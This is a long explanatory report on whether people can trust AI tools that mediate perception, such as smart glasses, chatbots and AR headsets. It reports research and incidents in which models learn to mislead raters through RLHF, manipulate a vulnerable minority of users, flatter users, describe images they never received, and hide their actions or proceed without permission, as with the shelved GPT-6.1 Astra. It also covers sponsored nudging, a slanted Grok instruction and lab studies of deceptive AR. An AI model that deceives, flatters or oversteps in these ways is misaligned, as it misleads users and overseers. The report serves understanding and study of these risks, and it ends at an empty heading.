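# Whether People Can Trust AI Systems That Mediate Their Perception

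## What does it mean for an AI system to mediate perception?

An AI system mediates a person's perception when the person sees, hears or learns about their surroundings, or about the news, through it. Examples of such AI perception tools are glasses that describe a street aloud and an assistant that summarizes forty messages in two sentences. People were worried about these tools before most of them existed. In 2015, the online magazine Edge asked scientists and writers its annual question, which was about machines that think. The security engineer Ross Anderson answered that the shock would come from machines that use AI to augment human perception, rather than from machines that think.

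In his short essay *He Who Pays The AI, Calls The Tune*, Anderson argues that deceivers and the people trying to catch them have long been evenly matched, because people have looked at each other with much the same eyes and brains for millions of years. His examples range from body paint to a tailored jacket with four cuff buttons, and he thinks a Neolithic ancestor would have understood all of them. AI upsets this balance because people now leave a digital trail from which software can infer things they never chose to show. He credits the psychologist Michal Kosinski with showing that four Facebook "likes", on average, are enough to reveal whether someone is gay. Anderson compares this to a forest where every animal sees in black and white until a predator arrives that sees in colour. Half of the animals' camouflage then stops working, and they don't know which half.

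Anderson expected the police to be the first to want AI-mediated perception, perhaps as a glasses app that highlights passers-by with a history of violence. He wondered whether everyone would be wearing augmented reality goggles in twenty years' time. Perception would then no longer happen inside one head. People already used Google as a prosthesis for memory, and he expected them to use AI systems as "perceptual prostheses". He predicted that governments would use these tools to influence what people perceive, as China already censored search results. In the West, he expected advertisers to buy and sell what people see, because he saw no other way to pay for the system.

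The essay describes two dangers, first that other people's machines will see through you, and then that your own machine will show you a false world. Only the second is about trusting a tool, but the first helps explain why refusing the tool may not be a comfortable way out, since a person relying on unaided eyes would be at a disadvantage. O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues go further in *Augmenting People, Places & Media* (2023), an essay on the harms of everyday augmented reality. They forecast that wearers will be no more able to opt out than people can opt out of smartphones today. Buyers currently pay for the hardware themselves, which partly answers Anderson's closing question. Meta's glasses cost from under $300 to $799, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Samsung take on Meta with AI smart glasses* (2026).

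### Four ways to stand between a person and the world

A shopper in a pharmacy might pick up a box of painkillers whose small print warns against taking them with blood thinners. If an AI tool mediates what the shopper sees, the way it works determines how easily it could hide that warning and how easily the shopper could find it anyway.

Some tools add an overlay, which is virtual content drawn over a view of the real world. The social media company Snap presented glasses that do this in *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* (2026). UploadVR's *Snap Opens Preorders For Specs, True AR Glasses Shipping This Fall* (2026) reports that they cost $2,195, are planned for release in autumn 2026, and have a 51-degree diagonal field of view. In Snap's demonstration, the glasses drew walking directions on the street. The wearer looks through clear lenses and still sees everything the drawing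 does not cover. A bright "safe" label could cover the small print, but the shopper could lift the glasses and read the print underneath.

A pass-through display replaces the wearer's entire view with video. Apple's Vision Pro headset sends camera feeds to screens in front of the eyes, and The Shortcut's *Snapchat's $2,195 AR glasses ship this fall* (2026) emphasizes this difference from Snap's lenses. While the headset is on, its wearer sees the box only on video. Software could in principle change a word on the label or remove the whole line without the result looking like an addition. O'Hagan and colleagues speak of technology that can "alter, augment, diminish" perception. Diminishing is the worrying case here, because a wearer who never sees a warning has no reason to suspect that one is missing. The wearer can check the label without the system's help by taking the headset off.

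Other tools describe the world in words without changing what the user sees. Google's glasses, made with Samsung and two eyewear brands, have a camera and speakers but no screen. *Google unveils Gemini-powered intelligent eyewear* (Shivam, 2026), published when US pre-orders opened in November, reports that wearers can ask the Gemini assistant about whatever they are looking at, and that a feature called Guided Vision speaks descriptions of surroundings and text for people who are blind or have low vision. A sighted shopper can check the assistant's description of a product by reading the box, but a blind shopper may have nothing to compare it with. Google offers a link to a trained human interpreter, who would bring a second judgement but would rely on the same camera.

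The last form is selection, in which the tool determines which parts of a larger stock of information reach the person, often in summary. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses can now recap missed conversations, according to *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026), the half-year report of EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes them with Meta. A chatbot does the same with a larger body of information when it answers a question about the day's news. The full messages are still on the wearer's phone, but a summary need not show where it left something out, and people use summaries to avoid reading the rest. If the recap omits a relative's message about the blood thinners, the shopper sees no sign that anything is missing.

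A headset can be easier to check than a text summary, even though it is the more dramatic technology. The wearer can remove a headset in seconds, while checking a summary properly means doing all the reading it was supposed to save. Products also combine these forms. Snap's glasses, for example, draw overlays and have an assistant that answers questions about what the wearer is looking at.

### How many people use these tools

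EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) supports the best-known sales figure for AI glasses, reporting more than 7 million units sold in 2025, including Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta. BGR's *New Investigation Reveals Smart Glasses Are Recording Your Most Private Moments* (2026) puts the combined total for 2023 and 2024 at two million. Revenue from the glasses almost doubled year on year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company's half-year report. Growth then slowed sharply, and Smirnova's *EssilorLuxottica bat les attentes au T3 malgré un ralentissement des lunettes connectées* reported 20% growth for the third quarter and wearables revenue of €486 million, which also includes the group's hearing glasses.

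Market researchers disagree about how fast shipments of AI glasses grew across all brands. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reports 4.2 million units for the first half of 2026, up 127% on a year earlier, while Counterpoint puts growth at 263% for the same period. The two firms presumably define the category differently, and it would be a mistake to combine one firm's total with the other's growth rate, or either firm's figures with EssilorLuxottica's sales.

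Counterpoint's *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026* (Tang, 2026) found that 96% of the AI glasses shipped had no display, so they cannot overlay anything on the wearer's view. Pass-through headsets are also a small and shrinking market. *Consumers swap bulky VR headsets for lightweight XR glasses* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) gives Omdia's figure of 1.9 million headsets and display glasses for the first half of 2026, down 38.7%. About a quarter of those were glasses, so at most roughly 1.4 million were pass-through headsets.

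Anderson imagined goggles, but the typical wearable perception tool of late 2026 has a camera and speaks to its wearer. That could change, since Google and Samsung plan models with displays for 2027, and shipments of glasses with displays grew 449% from a small base, according to FutureFive's *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%* (2026). The same Counterpoint data give Meta about 94% of the market for glasses without displays, while Omdia puts its share of all AI glasses at 81.3%. On either count, Meta's decisions about what its assistant mentions would reach most wearers.

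Sales of the glasses are also a poor measure of how many people use AI to mediate their perception. Omdia's analyst attributes demand to hands-free photos and open-ear audio as well as AI assistance, so some owners of those 7 million pairs may use them mainly for photos and audio. The sales figures also leave out phones and computers, where most people probably encounter AI summaries.

### Error, deception and manipulation

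Suppose two shoppers wear glasses that read a painkiller box aloud, and both pairs skip the warning about blood thinners. One pair skips it because glare hid the line from the camera. The other skips it because the painkiller's seller paid the maker of the glasses to leave out the warnings on the seller's products. Both shoppers hear the same words and may take the same pill.

The glare case is an error, a false or misleading output that serves no one's purpose and that nothing in the system's training or design favoured. The paid case is deception, the systematic production of false beliefs in a user because those beliefs serve some goal. The goal may belong to a person or company, or the trained model itself may be pursuing it. The two cases differ in why the output is false, which the shopper can't tell from the output alone.

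Manipulation is wider in one respect, because it doesn't need a falsehood. It means steering a person's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass their judgement. Glasses could read every box correctly and still manipulate a shopper by always starting with the brand whose seller paid, reading it in a warmer voice, and mentioning the cheaper equivalent only when asked. A clearly marked advertisement that the shopper can weigh up is ordinary persuasion. O'Hagan and colleagues describe augmented reality advertising that is closer to manipulation, such as background advertisements at the edge of vision, and they raise the possibility that users might consent to manipulation in return for cheaper hardware.

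Manipulation and deception overlap. If a shopper's glasses read out only the reassuring lines on a box of painkillers, they read out nothing false, but the shopper wrongly concludes that the pills are safe with blood thinners. If the glasses pick those lines because that conclusion helps sell the pills, this is manipulation by slanted selection. It is also deception, because the shopper ends up with a false belief that serves the seller.

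### Does deception need intent?

The paid case feels easy to judge because somebody signed a contract. It is harder when nobody decides to hide warnings. Suppose the maker trains its assistant partly on sales commissions. Readings that skip warnings lead to more purchases, so training gradually favours skipping them. Is the shopper a victim of deception, or of a badly trained machine?

On the intentional view, deception requires a deceiver who means to create a false belief. The broad traditional definition, to cause someone to believe what is false, doesn't require intent, so it would count a stick that looks bent in water as a deceiver. Adding intent fixes this and gives us someone to blame. But then whether the commission case is deception depends on whether a language model can intend anything, which philosophers have not settled, or on whether some manager noticed the pattern and kept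 quiet. The answers to those questions don't change the shopper's position.

On the functional view, a system can deceive without literally having beliefs or goals. Peter Park and colleagues take this view in their 2024 survey of AI deception, where they define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The commission-trained glasses deceive by this definition because their training rewarded them for producing the false belief. Applying the definition requires evidence about what produced the behaviour, which outsiders often can't get. It also allows for deception with no obvious culprit, which some people will consider a misuse of the word.

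In *Deceitful Media*, a history of AI as a technology of illusion, Natale (2021) argues that deception is a basic ingredient of AI products. He coins the term "banal deception" for the mild, everyday kind, which users take for granted and get some value from. It also leaves room for imagination. For example, each listener can imagine a character behind a voice that has no body. Designers build this deception in on purpose, which is why Natale prefers "deception" to "illusion". People say goodnight to voice assistants while knowing that the software doesn't sleep. Natale doesn't see such users as dupes, because going along with the effect makes the product more useful to them.

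Natale anticipates the objection that this makes deception indistinguishable from normal perception. He replies that deception ranges from outright fraud to less clear-cut forms that people often don't recognise as deception, and that how acceptable a case is depends on its consequences. He doesn't call the banal kind harmless. A companion chatbot's charm looks innocent until its maker uses the attachment to shift someone's politics. This warning is fair, and it applies to glasses too, because a fluent, friendly voice makes a reading of a medicine box sound as if someone careful had looked at it. But Natale's definition of deception is too broad to settle whether to trust the glasses. If every talking product deceives, knowing that a particular pair of glasses does so doesn't help the shopper decide whether to take the pill. She needs to know whether what the glasses say about the box is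 true, and banal deception mostly concerns what the tool seems to be.

The functional definition suits that question best, and the key word in it is "because". A rough test is whether the false belief would go away if it no longer benefited anyone. Removing the seller's contract, or the commission in training, should bring back a warning that was hidden for that reason, but not one hidden by glare. The test also handles a case in between, where the maker discovers that an accidental misreading raises sales and leaves it in place for that reason. The error has then become deception, even though the software hasn't changed.

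### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when it could fail them. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whether or not the person trusts it. People often have one without the other. A blind shopper with nobody to ask may rely on glasses she doesn't trust, while a sighted shopper may trust his completely and still read the box himself out of habit. Sales figures are weak evidence of either trust or reliance.

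A system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be depended on. Whether people's trust matches a system's trustworthiness from case to case is the problem of calibrated trust. Trustworthiness has two parts, competence and honesty, and a tool can have one without the other. Glasses with a poor camera may misread labels without any bias, while glasses with excellent text recognition are better able to hide a warning, because the software has to find the line before it can leave it out.

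An accuracy score can miss this distinction. Suppose two pairs of glasses each read 1,000 medicine boxes, ten of them made by one seller. The first pair misreads ten boxes at random, and the second misreads exactly that seller's ten. Both score 99%, but for a shopper who buys that brand, the second pair is wrong every time, and reading the box again won't help.

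## Who or what could make such a system deceive its user?

When a shopper's smart glasses describe a box of painkillers to her, a warning on the box could get lost in four places. The camera has to capture the small print, and a model has to turn the picture into words. The company that runs the model gives it instructions about what to mention and in what tone, usually in a text the shopper never sees. Finally, the glasses have to speak the answer or show it on a display.

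Companies already alter the camera's picture before the model gets it. Juston Payne, a product director at Google, said in Tom's Guide's *I asked Google how they're going to overcome the 'pervert glasses' backlash* (2026) that the company's new glasses redact faces before the video reaches the Gemini app on the wearer's phone. This protects passers-by, and Google is open about it. But software at the same stage could blank out a line of small print, and Gemini would then accurately describe a doctored picture.

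Advertisers, governments and intruders could all have reasons to make such a system deceive its user. The system could also mislead its user without anyone intending it, because a model's training can favour false answers.

### Those who pay

Sellers want shoppers to buy their brand. The easiest way for them to influence the system is probably through its instructions, because one added sentence there can change every answer without retraining.

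Anderson expected advertisers to pay for AI perception, and they have begun to pay for ads in chatbots. OpenAI announced a US test of ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), limited to adults on ChatGPT's free version and its $8-a-month Go plan. The company reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August the ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion. In October it expanded them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Digiday's *In graphic detail* (2026) cites data showing that the ads still reach only 43.4% of eligible ChatGPT users in the US. Google has also put ads in its AI answers, and Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) reports which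 kinds of shopping attract them.

ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer with a label. OpenAI's central promise, which it calls "answer independence", is that ads do not influence the answers. It also said it would keep ads away from conversations about health during the test, so a question about painkillers and blood thinners should not have triggered one. As long as the company keeps these promises, the ads are ordinary persuasion. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. A year later he was more open to ads, but he still said that letting companies pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic".

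OpenAI has a financial reason to weaken the separation between ads and advice. Most of its advertisers' campaigns are now billed by the click or aimed at a result such as a sale, so the company does better when ads change what people do. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets the conversation over several turns, runs the auction between advertisers and serves the ad. One system therefore works out what the user wants in order to sell advertisers access to that moment, while another gives the user advice, and outsiders can't inspect how the two are kept separate.

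OpenAI has already weakened one of its promises. Its help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, used to say that product results were "not ads, nor influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* reported in November 2026 that the page still says the results are not ads but no longer mentions partnerships. AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* offers the "cynical take" that OpenAI is leaving room for partners to influence recommendations outside official ads. That is possible, but a lawyer wary of absolute statements could have made the same edit, and the change is not evidence that anyone has paid for a recommendation.

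Partnerships can also affect what people see, even when nobody pays for rank. OpenAI tells merchants that product data from the shop platform Shopify already flow into ChatGPT, which helps products appear "more accurately and completely". Other merchants can apply to send their own data. A shop that neither uses Shopify nor sends its own data may look worse than its competitors, even though nobody decided to rank it lower.

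Researchers can more easily test whether a model would follow an instruction to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes how Wu and colleagues, acting as the company running the assistant, gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The follow-up found that a user's request for a table, roughly twenty words long, was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This is encouraging, but it only helps users who think to ask for a table.

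Chatbots that express personal preferences may make paid advice harder to recognise. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) evaluated 1,536 answers to shopping questions. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. The audit doesn't show that anyone paid for those preferences. But chatbots have no experience of owning products, so saying which one they would buy is a good example of Natale's banal deception, and it would be very useful to a sponsor.

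Payne told Tom's Guide that visual data from Google's glasses are "not used for targeting ads" or for training Gemini, and that human raters can't look at them. This promise doesn't cover the wearer's spoken questions or rule out a sponsor influencing what Gemini recommends. Glasses without a display would also have to speak any ad aloud. A phone can show an ad in a labelled box below the answer, but a voice would have to tell the wearer where the advice ends and the ad begins.

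### Does augmented reality make paid influence worse?

*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) argues that augmented reality can place a sponsor's message, with no box or label, inside what the wearer takes to be the real world, and that AI can then adjust the message to each wearer until it works.

Rosenberg's argument starts with "distal attribution", the brain's tendency to assign a sensation to something out in the world. A hiker whose stick sinks into mud feels the push in her hand but perceives soft ground at the other end of the stick. Rosenberg thinks people can perceive virtual objects as real in the same way if the objects behave consistently, which means staying in place, responding naturally when the wearer interacts with them, and keeping sight, sound and touch synchronized. In early experiments at a US Air Force laboratory,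 a delay of just 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect. Picture quality matters much less, since people in a dim room don't doubt that a table is real unless something inconsistent happens, such as a leg passing through it.

Once an advertisement passes this test, the wearer may no longer recognise it as one. Rosenberg imagines a virtual passer-by, visible only to the targeted sports fan, wearing a team jersey that promotes a nearby sports bar. Software could also hide things, for example by drawing construction fences over a homeless encampment.

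The system Rosenberg describes would act on its wearer much as a thermostat acts on a house. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off. The system would take a sponsor's goal as its target, try some form of influence, measure the wearer's reaction and adjust. In his main example, a man who wants a new car overhears a virtual couple in a coffeehouse praising theirs. The software tracks his gaze, pupils and breathing to determine whether the couple should talk about the engine or the sound system. Rosenberg would ban such feedback loops and require paid virtual objects to look different from real ones, perhaps by glowing.

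Rosenberg's claim about perception has the best support, since it draws on experiments about when people accept virtual objects as part of a scene. He also cites research in which blending a little of a person's own face into an artificial one increased that person's trust. But accepting that a virtual jersey is there is very different from buying a drink at the bar. Rosenberg describes the full loop only as a design, and he reports no experiment in which it changed what a wearer bought or believed. The coffeehouse and the fences are hypothetical, and two of his other illustrations are short films.

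Hardware also limits such deception. Rosenberg himself says that today's smart glasses only annotate the view, and that the stronger effect requires pass-through headsets like the Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3, which far fewer people buy.

Parts of Rosenberg's forecast have come closer in chatbots. He predicted "virtual spokespersons" who would promote a sponsor's products in conversation. Companies can now sponsor their own AI agents inside ChatGPT, and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that OpenAI has opened the feature to businesses outside the US. According to StartupCafe's *OpenAI introduce profiluri pentru afaceri în ChatGPT*, OpenAI labels the sponsored placements and doesn't pass users' conversations to the businesses. The labels meet one of Rosenberg's demands, that users know who is paying.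 Ordinary online advertising also has a mild version of his loop, in which a system learns which ads lead to purchases and shows more of them. OpenAI sells this kind of optimization, but it applies to the choice of ad and doesn't involve tracking users' pupils.

The most convincing part of Rosenberg's argument is that a talking agent may have a record of a user's tastes and of what persuaded her last time, while she knows nothing about its aims and can't check its facts fast enough to keep up with the conversation. This doesn't depend on augmented reality, so it also applies to glasses that only speak, which are nearly all the AI glasses people buy.

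### States

Governments may want to hide information from people or have them believe an official version of events. They can require companies to filter answers or change the system's instructions, or they can shape the model through its training data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A 2025 US executive order instead required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of political neutrality.

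In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured how Chinese censorship affects deployed models. They put 145 questions about sensitive subjects in Chinese politics, including some that the Chinese government had censored elsewhere, to models from China, such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and to models from the American companies OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, compared with under 3% for the American models. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

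A refusal is censorship, but it hardly deceives users, because they can see that something is missing. Inaccurate answers are more worrying and harder to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Someone may have trained the model to steer people away from him, or it may have made up an answer because censors had removed him from its training text. In the second case, no one designed that particular falsehood, though the missing text still served the censors. The Chinese models also censored more than the American ones when answering in English, where missing Chinese text should matter less, which suggests deliberate adjustment.

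The study covered only Chinese politics, so it can't show whether American models have blind spots about American politics. It also tested models with text questions and didn't test glasses. But Alibaba and Xiaomi sell AI glasses with their own assistants, and a wearer who asks one about a monument could face the same restrictions.

### Intruders

Assistants learn from the web and search it for answers, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of deceiving an assistant's users without breaking into the company that runs it. With smart glasses, a sign in the street can serve the same purpose, because the camera can pass its text to the model. The motive may be fraud, advertising or politics.

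A well-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the network, and the chatbots repeated those claims in about a third of their answers.

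Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an audit of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. The researchers think this happens mainly when reliable sources have written little about a topic, so the chatbot has little else to cite. The two results are easier to reconcile if NewsGuard's is read as a worst-case test, since NewsGuard started from falsehoods it already knew were circulating. Both results show that planted claims can reach users of ordinary products, though the measured rates differ.

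Trusting a chatbot's owner isn't enough, because an intruder can use the chatbot to deceive its user even if the owner is entirely honest. The falsehood need not serve any goal of the chatbot or its maker.

Someone inside the company can do more with less effort. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval, and the company removed the line. A single sentence was enough to slant the selection of sources in a product sold to the public. Users caught it because Grok revealed its instructions when asked, and a more careful insider could have prevented that.

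### The model itself

A model can also learn to mislead people when no one wants it to. The risk comes from training models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text. They have it write several answers to the same question and ask people which they prefer. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. None of these steps directly checks whether an answer is true. The raters are supposed to check, but they can do so only when they know the truth or have time to find it.

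Suppose glare hides the last line of a medicine label in a photo, and the rater sees the same photo as the model. The model can admit that it can't read the line, or it can make up something plausible. Suppose also that raters approve of the admission 40% of the time, because it isn't very helpful, and approve of invented lines 80% of the time, because they catch one in five. Training then pushes the model towards inventing the line.

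More generally, if *c* is the share of inventions that raters catch and *h* is the share of honest admissions they approve of, training favours invention whenever 1 − *c* is greater than *h*. Developers can raise *c* by hiring better raters, and raise *h* by teaching raters to value honest uncertainty. But training may lower *c* over time, because the inventions that raters catch lose points and the model learns to produce the kind they miss. The false line is then not just an error, even though the glare is an accident, because training favoured it.

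*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training a model on human feedback can make it mislead people. Given three to ten minutes, people judged answers from models before and after this training, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. The researchers knew the correct answers. Training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the trained models made up evidence or cited only the parts of a passage that supported their answer.

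The models were small by today's standards, and judges with more time would presumably have caught more. The experiment is still important because the researchers used a fairly standard procedure and got misleading answers without training the models to mislead anyone.

A model may also learn to mislead only some people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This would barely change a model's average score, just as misreading only one seller's boxes would barely change the average accuracy of a pair of AI glasses.

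The problem has since appeared outside experiments. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that led it to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. On the functional view of deception, this comes close to a real case, since the model encouraged false beliefs in its users at least partly because people reward agreement.

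When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it described a test in which it removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI explained that models may learn to lie about completing a task, or to sound too sure of an uncertain answer, because this earns a high reward in training. The improvement is large, but it would be alarming for an assistant in someone's glasses to describe an image it never received, and a 9% rate would still matter to a person who can't see.

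In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model wasn't honest with testers about which actions it had taken. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, so deception was only part of the reason for the decision.

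Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says OpenAI wants a model that keeps working on hard tasks but respects its limits. OpenAI plans to reuse the underlying model, look for the cause of the problems and reward the correct behaviour in further training. That may well help, but someone still has to recognise the correct behaviour to reward it.

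These accounts don show how often the model misled its testers. False reports about its own actions also differ from false reports about the world, but the difference would be small for a shopper who asks whether her glasses have read the whole label. If they answer yes after reading only half of it, she will believe that the other half contains no warning.

### From chatbots to glasses

The evidence from products in public use comes from chatbots, whose users have encountered political censorship, planted claims, a slanted instruction and an update that made a chatbot flatter them. The sponsored flight, the missing images and GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports all come from tests. None of these cases involves glasses or a headset deceiving the wearer, whether to benefit a company or to serve the model's own goals.

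Some of the causes could still carry over from chatbots to glasses, because the two often share models. A tendency that Gemini picked up in training would remain when it answered through a speaker in the frame. Advertising is less certain to carry over, since companies can set different rules for different products, as Google has done with visual data.

Deception through smart glasses would also be hard to document. An investigator would need to show that false or slanted answers repeatedly favor the same side, with some evidence that they do so because someone benefits. This is hard even with typed shopping questions. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. When ChatGPT and Gemini were asked the same question, they had no source website in common in 76.7% of comparisons. The versions that companies offer to programmers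 are easier to test in bulk, but their source websites overlapped with those of the chatbots by an average of only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. A spoken description of a street corner would be even harder to audit, because the traffic and light will have changed before anyone can ask again.

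## Do people notice when an AI display alters what they see?

An outside auditor would struggle to catch a headset deceiving its wearer, so a lot depends on whether the wearer notices. Researchers have tested this in laboratories by deliberately showing people false views, so the results concern deception rather than honest mistakes. In every case, a researcher rather than an AI model decided what to hide or invent.

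### Swapping the whole view

*SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) describes a study in which 20 people wore a pass-through headset that replaced live video of the room with a 3D reconstruction, distorted what they saw, and then switched back to the video. None of them noticed the switch, and only one noticed the distortion. The researchers then told them that a manipulation had taken place and repeated the procedure, but the participants still couldn't detect the switch.

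It's easy to miss a change you have no reason to expect. The second run is more worrying because these people had just learned that the headset had misled them, and knowing this didn't help them notice changes. More exact instructions about what to look for might have helped.

This kind of research usually aims for fairly harmless distortions. In redirected walking, for example, the display turns the scene slightly more or less than the wearer turns their head, so that someone exploring a large virtual space stays inside a small real room. But once the wearer is looking at a computer model of a room, software could use the same method to remove a warning sign as easily as it rotates a wall.

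None of the 20 wearers noticed, but a sample that small is still compatible with about one wearer in seven noticing. The method also starts from a reconstruction of the place, so it probably works much better in a quiet room than on a street full of traffic.

*Comparative Analysis of Change Blindness in Virtual Reality and Augmented Reality Environments* (Kim, Han and Cho, 2023) defines change blindness as failing to notice a change that happens during a brief interruption or distraction. If the warning on a box of painkillers vanished while a shopper glanced away, she could notice only by comparing the box with her memory of it, which may not be detailed enough.

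Keyvanara and Allison, in *Inattentional Blindness in Virtual Reality Multisensory Tasks*, describe inattentional blindness as failing to perceive something visible because one's attention is elsewhere. It can happen even when nothing changes. For example, a shopper looking for the price may never see the warning printed beside it. Wombacher and colleagues designed their switch to exploit both kinds of blindness.

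Eye movements can also hide an update to the display. The eyes frequently make rapid jumps called saccades, and Keyvanara explains in *Perceptual Manipulations for Hiding Image Transformations in Virtual Reality* that the brain suppresses visual signals during each jump.

People miss changes even when searching for them. In *Change Blindness in 3D Virtual Reality*, Vasser, Kängsepp and Aru (2015) had people explore virtual scenes through a headset and look for an object that changed whenever it was out of view. They missed up to a quarter of the changes. Among the 50 people tested in the laboratory, a search lasted 27 seconds on average. Finding the change was their only task, and few people would spend that long checking a pharmacy shelf for tampering.

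Wearing a pass-through headset may itself make changes harder to spot. *Passthrough Rigidity* (2026) recorded people's eye and head movements during a block-building task. Headset wearers moved their heads less, made shorter eye movements and kept their gaze closer to the centre, which the researchers attributed to restricted side vision. The study didn't test whether anyone noticed an altered view, but wearers who rarely look towards the edges will probably miss more of what happens there.

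Consumer hardware can already alter a live view, though outside developers can't always do so without the wearer noticing. *ShadAR* (2026) describes software for Meta's Quest 3 headset that changes the look of the wearer's surroundings on request. Meta doesn't let developers modify the headset's own 3D view of the room, so the software replaces that view with a flat picture from one camera. A wearer would probably notice the loss of depth. Meta itself wouldn't face this restriction.

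### False objects in a real room

A less drastic manipulation leaves most of the view alone but adds things to it or disguises things already there. In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers in security and mixed reality to invent harmful manipulations of this kind. Their 36 scenarios included a fake "Closed" sign that sends customers elsewhere and a virtual pet that lures children. The team then built four manipulations for the Apple Vision Pro and tested them on 26 people, who thought they were evaluating helpful apps.

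In one task, people assembled physical blocks while the headset displayed a model to build. Three virtual blocks that looked like real ones were mixed in with the real blocks on the table. Touching a virtual block made it disappear and started a ten-second video advertisement. All 26 people touched at least one. Of these, 22 mistook it for a real block, while the others were curious or checking. Ten of the 22 made the mistake twice and another five all three times, so discovering one fake didn't reliably help people spot the next.

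In another task, people had to tidy a desk by following a list that included throwing paper into a bin, pouring water into a cup and filing documents in a tray. The headset drew flowers on the bin, so it looked like a flower pot. It also drew pens and scissors in the cup and fruit in the tray. Twenty-two people gave up on throwing away the paper because they concluded there was no bin. Seventeen gave up on the cup, but only seven on the tray, since most people noticed that the fruit was virtual and worked out there was a container underneath.

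Spotting a fake could also mislead people. Eleven participants could tell that the flowers on the bin were virtual, but they assumed the whole flower pot was virtual too and did not consider that something real might be beneath the flowers. One person still saw the tray as a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit was fake.

The participants also shopped, choosing between pairs of physically identical products. The headset gave the products in each pair different surfaces and always put the more attractive one on the more expensive item. One T-shirt had a Nike logo and the other said "Abibas". The notebooks had a pleasant or an unpleasant picture, and the canvas bags had a friendly or a hostile slogan. Between 85% and 88% of participants, depending on the product, made choices that the researchers attributed to the false surfaces. Of the 22 people influenced by the logos, 19 preferred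 the Nike shirt.

Many of these shoppers knew that the designs were virtual but still used them to choose. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost". This may reflect the task more than people's judgement, because nobody was spending their own money. Shoppers might mind more if they had to pay extra for a notebook whose picture would disappear when they took off the headset.

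Between tasks, people followed arrows that the headset drew on the floor. A virtual wet-floor sign, folding table and stack of boxes stood along the route. Twenty-three of the 26 people walked around at least one of these obstacles, although only three believed they were real. The other 20 still had good reason to do so, since walking around a table takes little effort and, as one person pointed out, the virtual object "might be hiding something real underneath".

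### What the wearers made of it

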